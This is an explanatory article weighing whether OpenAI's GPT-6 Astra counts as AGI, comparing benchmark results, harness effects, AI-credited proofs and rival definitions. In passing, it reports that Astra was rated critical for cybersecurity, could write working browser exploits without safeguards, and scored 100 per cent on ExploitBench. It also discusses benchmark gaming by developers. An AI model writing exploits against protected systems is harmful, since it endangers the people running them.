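Astra can operate other software itself instead of only advising the user. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It is also the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

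OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought the company had reached AGI, but that readers should decide for themselves. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", and that everyone has their own definition. He came closest to defining AGI when he asked whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes.

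The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes to Brockman OpenAI's definition of AGI as "generally smarter than humans". The AGI Society, which runs the conference series that grew out of Goertzel's work, found no specific definition or test in either executive's statement.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave no definition of AGI on 6 September, but he had used several before. In 2024 he defined it as the ability to pass almost any exam that people take, according to 虎嗅网. In March 2026 he accepted a test proposed by the podcaster Lex Fridman, whether AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion, and said AI could already do this. He added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable, Fortune reported. On an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, he called the AGI milestone senseless and said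 AI had already reached it for certain tasks, according to TechSpot.

Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expected to supply 400,000 more chips. That is a reason to want evidence beyond Huang's word, though it doesn't make him wrong. Not all of OpenAI's leaders shared his enthusiasm. On the day of his post, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

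Outside OpenAI, the replies depended on each person's standard:

- ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test that produced Astra's most striking score, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* it called the result a major milestone and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.
- Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, took AGI to mean matching *all* human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.
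- Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, rejected the claim because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by.
- Blaise Agüera y Arcas thought the announcement came years late. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article in *Scientific American*.

Even Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), but he predicted that it would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and do best where someone can check the answer. When Huang posted three days later, Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions". His own standard is a list of ten tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

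### ARC-AGI-3, a test without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 simple turn-based games, only some of which are public. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to learn by trial and error how to move, how combat works and how the patrols behave. A good player explores, forms an idea of how the game works, guesses the goal and plans a route to it.

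People can solve every game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. It set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Counting actions matters because a program that tries everything will often find the solution eventually.

The best models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*. Four months after ARC Prize analysed those results, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

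Both set-ups used the same model but different scaffolds, or harnesses. Astra plays by sending a request for each step and reading the reply. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down, so the rest of its reasoning is lost between requests. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

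| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's reasoning time greatly affects the scores in the left-hand column, though they do not consistently rise or fall with it, and has little effect on those in the right-hand column. This suggests that Astra could work out almost all of the games, and that it lost most of its points in the standard harness because the notes it left itself were not good enough.

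The fairer figure depends on the comparison. For comparing Astra with people, the 99.9 per cent is fairer because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. For comparing different companies' models, the standard harness is better because every model faces the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it anyway. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 per cent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although a footnote mentions the special harness only for Astra. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still a large increase over Sol's score.

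ARC Prize had said before Astra that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and closed goals, unlike much of what people have to learn.

### Results at a desk

OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, also includes results from tests of office work, computer use and knowledge. The last column gives the highest score the announcement lists for any Claude model.

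| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very advanced mathematics | 83.0 | 97.6 | 87.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7 | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 53.6 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| AutomationBench | Office procedures | 18.1 | 41.4 | 31.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | Not given | 57.2 | 65.0 |
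| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

On the broad index in the last row, Astra was 0.3 points ahead of its predecessor and behind three Claude models, two of which were released before it. This weakens the claim that AGI arrived on 3 September in particular. If Astra was AGI because of its general ability, some of those models probably were too. Brockman based his case more on computer use, where he said the model had crossed a threshold for him. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored about seven points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and took roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

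These figures come from the company that sells the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of the announcement and found five changed figures. The hallucination rate listed for Astra went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back within a short time.

In November the research group Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to the September model, averaged 65 per cent of the standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. In research tasks the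 models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings mattered, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

Epoch AI is one small employer with unusual work, and its staff are probably much more capable than the average office worker. But unlike most of the tests in the table, this one includes a direct comparison with people who do the job for a living.

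### Whose proofs?

Mathematical results from the same autumn support the opposite conclusion. At Astra's launch, OpenAI credited the model with helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 shortly before. Within days, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

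On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. No human mathematician has a record like this, and it would be strange to deny that a machine that can do this is intelligent in some important way.

The proofs are less clear evidence of what GPT-6 Astra itself could do. The AGI Society points out that an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. Another unreleased model wrote the October manuscripts. Released models also contributed. In late November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas behind a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. But people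 who cite the proofs as evidence that AGI arrived in September are combining the abilities of several systems, some of which nobody outside OpenAI could use.

### Human level on most cognitive tasks

Legg and Goertzel define AGI as a system that can do the cognitive tasks that people typically do, and Astra has a good claim to meet that definition. It does advanced mathematics, operates ordinary software, writes programs, discusses almost any subject and learns unfamiliar games faster than the median player.

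Some researchers thought machines had reached this point well before Astra. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. They wrote that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, and that people often demand far more of machines. No person is perfect or able to do everything, so a machine doesn't have to be either, and it doesn't have to think like a human. They added that we credit strangers with general intelligence after a conversation and some evidence of what they can do, and that language models have provided plenty of both.

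Chen and colleagues also considered the objection that language models lack goals of their own and wait for someone to prompt them. They replied that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. On their view, general intelligence arrived before much autonomy did, whereas OpenAI's Charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI.

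Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature*. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. They say "general" was historically supposed to mean this flexibility, not statistical approximation.

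The spring results on ARC-AGI-3 supported the critics. Models newer than any Chen and colleagues could have had in mind scored below 1 per cent on games that ordinary people solve, which is hard to reconcile with human-level flexibility. Astra's later performance on these games removed that evidence. Epoch AI's November results gave the critics new but weaker evidence, because failing to match a research institute's staff counts much less against a claim of human-level ability than failing at simple games does.

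So Astra probably qualifies as AGI under the definition's plain wording, if "most" means more than half and "people" means typical adults. It may not meet stricter definitions. Competent AGI in the Levels of AGI chart requires performance at or above the median of *skilled* adults, and most of the tests above have no such median to compare against. Burnell and colleagues would rule out a system that lags behind people on any of ten faculties, and nobody has published Astra's results on all ten. Walsh's version would rule out a system for one trivial failure.

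### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter sets a much higher bar, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The evidence suggests that Astra does not meet it. Its successor fell short of Epoch AI's staff on every task, and Astra failed more than half of AutomationBench. Astra also has no body, so it can't do the large share of paid work that is physical, such as cooking, nursing and bricklaying.

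OpenAI left GDPval, its own benchmark for valuable work, out of the launch materials. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* calls this an odd omission for a company that defines AGI by such work. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly on GDPval, but it means the claim that AGI had arrived lacks the most relevant score.

Financial markets offer an indirect check on the claim. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, interviewed the economist Basil Halperin, who thinks share prices are a poor guide because they respond to too many things. On the first trading day after Huang's post, the cloud company CoreWeave rose 15 per cent while Nvidia fell 2 per cent. Halperin looks instead at real interest rates (rates after inflation). If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save now, and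 borrowers will pay more for funds to invest, so rates should rise. His rule of thumb is that real rates rise by one percentage point for each extra point of growth, so growth of 10 per cent a year would mean real rates near 10 per cent.

Astra's release barely moved real interest rates, and a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. But interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong about a technology. Rates could also stay flat either because a machine can't do most work or because companies will be slow to adopt it, so they are better evidence about AI's expected influence than about its abilities.

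### Efficient learning of new skills

ARC Prize's definition makes adaptability the core of AGI. On ARC Prize's own test, Astra with the adapter beat the human baseline, using 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had predicted before launch that efficiency would still separate people from machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says this was wrong for the best models. Once such a model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

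This doesn't settle whether AGI had arrived. Counting actions leaves out what the model read beforehand. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet. But people also bring years of experience with objects, mazes and games. Astra was expensive too. Each full run of the test cost about $17,000 to $50,000, whereas ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

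Second, the definition refers to *any* skill a human can acquire, and winning small games with fixed rules is a modest sample of those.

The third concerns what the model retains afterwards. Astra's weights are the same after a game as before it, so the skill lasts only as long as the scaffold keeps the notes. Brockman thinks this may be enough. He told Stratechery that writing things down in a scratchpad goes "unreasonably far", and that two years earlier people expected models to need much longer contexts instead. An experimental feature in OpenAI's programming tool lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job. But Astra still has to look up what it has learned, whereas a person who has learned to drive can brake without consulting notes.

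By this definition, Astra passes within one kind of game, but whether it passes elsewhere is unresolved. The answer to whether Astra is AGI is therefore "probably", "no" or "in part", depending on which of the three definitions is used. Agüera y Arcas and Walsh may well agree on nearly everything Astra can do.

### Why it is hard to say where Astra lies

Astra is hard to rate partly because one could reasonably assess the bare model, the model with its best tools, or the product a customer gets, and the results would differ. Astra scored 37 points more on ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold than with another, so the model alone has no single score. More scaffolding doesn't always help, and Brockman said that some of the written instructions OpenAI's staff had built up for earlier models now made Astra perform worse. Without safeguards, Astra could write working attacks on well-defended browsers,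 but the version OpenAI put on sale in September refuses such requests.

A rating also depends on whether it describes a system's best performance or its dependable performance. OpenAI's tables report the highest score at any level of reasoning effort. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four attempts. The higher figure is relevant if the user can recognise a correct answer and discard the others; otherwise, the first-attempt figure is.

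The October proofs are a more extreme case. OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate is astonishing for unsolved mathematics, but it would be useless for routine work such as accounting.

Performance on tests can also differ from performance at work. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. Because models might have seen those weaknesses in training, OpenAI built a new version from ones discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39 per cent on it. The new set may be harder, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 5.5 per cent. But the perfect score was evidently a poor guide to how the model would do on fresh problems. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable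 5.2 were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks but 17 points apart on Epoch's real work. The older GPT-5.6 moved Halperin's iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

Whether Astra counts as AGI also depends on whether one judges a system by its average ability or its weakest. GPT-5's ten-domain score depended heavily on the averaging method for the same reason. Astra's average is very high, but Walsh's bet is about its weakest ability. A failure at some child's task matters little to someone who wants help with mathematics, but it should worry an employer who wants to let Astra work unsupervised for a week.

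### Standards that move

Each of these choices would be manageable if people kept to it, but they change the standards as machines meet them. Musser describes how researchers used to redraw the line between human and machine after every advance, from chess to chatbots, to keep the two apart. Agüera y Arcas says many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. Those people will find Astra disappointing, though it might have amazed them in 2020.

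In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of this kind of shift. Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which uses the standard of a well-educated adult, yet he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. According to Forrester, several of those tasks look more like superintelligence. That is a fair description, since one task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few educated adults could do. The accusation that Marcus shifted his standard is weaker, because he and Brundage published their list at the end of 2024, long before Astra existed. Astra now translates proofs from ordinary language into symbols, which was one of the earlier set of five tests that Morris and colleagues reviewed.

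Standards for AGI can also become easier to meet. Huang's first test was passing nearly every exam, and his next was a company briefly worth a billion dollars. After that he stated no test. Companies that profit from announcing AGI have as much reason to make the standard easier as professional sceptics have to make it harder.

Replacing a test isn't the same as changing a definition, though people often confuse the two. ARC Prize is already planning harder tests, which may cover open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, but its definition of AGI hasn't changed, and it had said in advance that ARC-AGI-3 would not be its last test. Similarly, adding a motorway section to a driving test because too many bad drivers have passed doesn't change what it means to drive well. People have reason to be suspicious when a new test appears only after a machine has passed the old one, because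 they can't tell whether the testers would ever have accepted a pass. Whatever its other faults, the Marcus–Brundage list avoids that problem because its ten tasks and pass mark are on record, and the bet runs until the end of 2027.
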